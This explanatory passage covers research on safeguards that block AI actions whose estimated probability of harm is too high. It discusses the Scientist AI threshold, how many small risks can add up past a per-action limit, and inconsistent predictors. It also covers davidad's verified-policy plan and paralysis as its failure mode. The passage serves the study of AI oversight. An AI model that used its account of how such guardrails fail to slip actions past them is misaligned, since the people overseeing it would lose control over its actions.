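Small increases can also add up. With a threshold of 0.5, ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would all pass, but together they could raise its probability from 1% to about 36%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit on total risk. It also proves a bound on the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors add up to more than this limit, provided that such predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them much. The bound doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, which are the errors premise 4 of the dilemma is about.

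The safeguard also assumes that giving no answer is the conservative option. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default to fall back on when its action is blocked. Falling back on a default answers the objection about harmful inaction only where a safe default exists, and someone has to find one for each use.

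The predictor's answers must also be consistent with each other. It can estimate the probability of harm directly, or estimate it under several possible explanations and take the average. If the direct estimate is 4% and the average is 6%, a 5% limit allows the action under the first method and blocks it under the second. Training is supposed to remove such differences. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models already give consistent answers without this training. It cites earlier work in which language models' probability judgments broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

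### Choosing tasks that avoid paralysis

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which David Dalrymple wrote in 2022 as davidad, proposes that people and AI systems build a detailed model of the world together. The model would leave some things open, so it would amount to a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. Before anyone used a policy, a program would have to prove that the policy was very likely to satisfy its safety requirements under every distribution in the set. Dalrymple later became a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and replaced this draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI.

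A commenter who summarised the plan thought much of its difficulty lay in choosing the set of models. The set must include a model that exposes whatever a dangerous policy hides. But if it allows every physically possible accident, such as the most extreme thermal fluctuations, no useful policy can pass. The commenter said a small example of a suitable set should be possible if the idea works, and that Dalrymple seemed to agree and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

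Dalrymple says that paralysis, where the "AI system does nothing", is the most likely way for his plan to fail. This is partly by design, since he wants any failure to show up before deployment, so that it doesn't cause a catastrophe. He has put the chance that the plan works in time at about 30%.

He replies that some ambitious tasks are narrow enough to specify without causing paralysis. He gives the example of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. The requirements cover only a few local effects, so the safeguard doesn't have to assess what the panels might do to the economy in a hundred years. If the robots can't find a safe way to install a panel, they can leave the roof as it was.

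Choosing a task for which the null action is safe and the relevant harms are limited seems the most promising way to avoid paralysis. The designers still have to set the limits. Some model will always give some probability to an insect being under a mounting bracket, so the robots can't work unless the requirement allows some probability of harm or defines "animal" more narrowly. For catastrophes, Dalrymple gives one event per thousand years as an example of a reasonable limit. That is about one in 365,000 per day, and even one model in the set with a higher risk would stop the work. He also accepts that tasks like this may not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

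None of these papers reports a test on a real task. The exploding bandit is a simulation with only 1,024 theories, all of which the agent can check. Cohen and Hutter prove theorems about an idealised agent and leave empirical comparisons for later. The 2026 Scientist AI paper sets requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't give a complete algorithm. The solar-panel robots would make a good first test if the engineers counted both the panels the robots installed and the animals they harmed.
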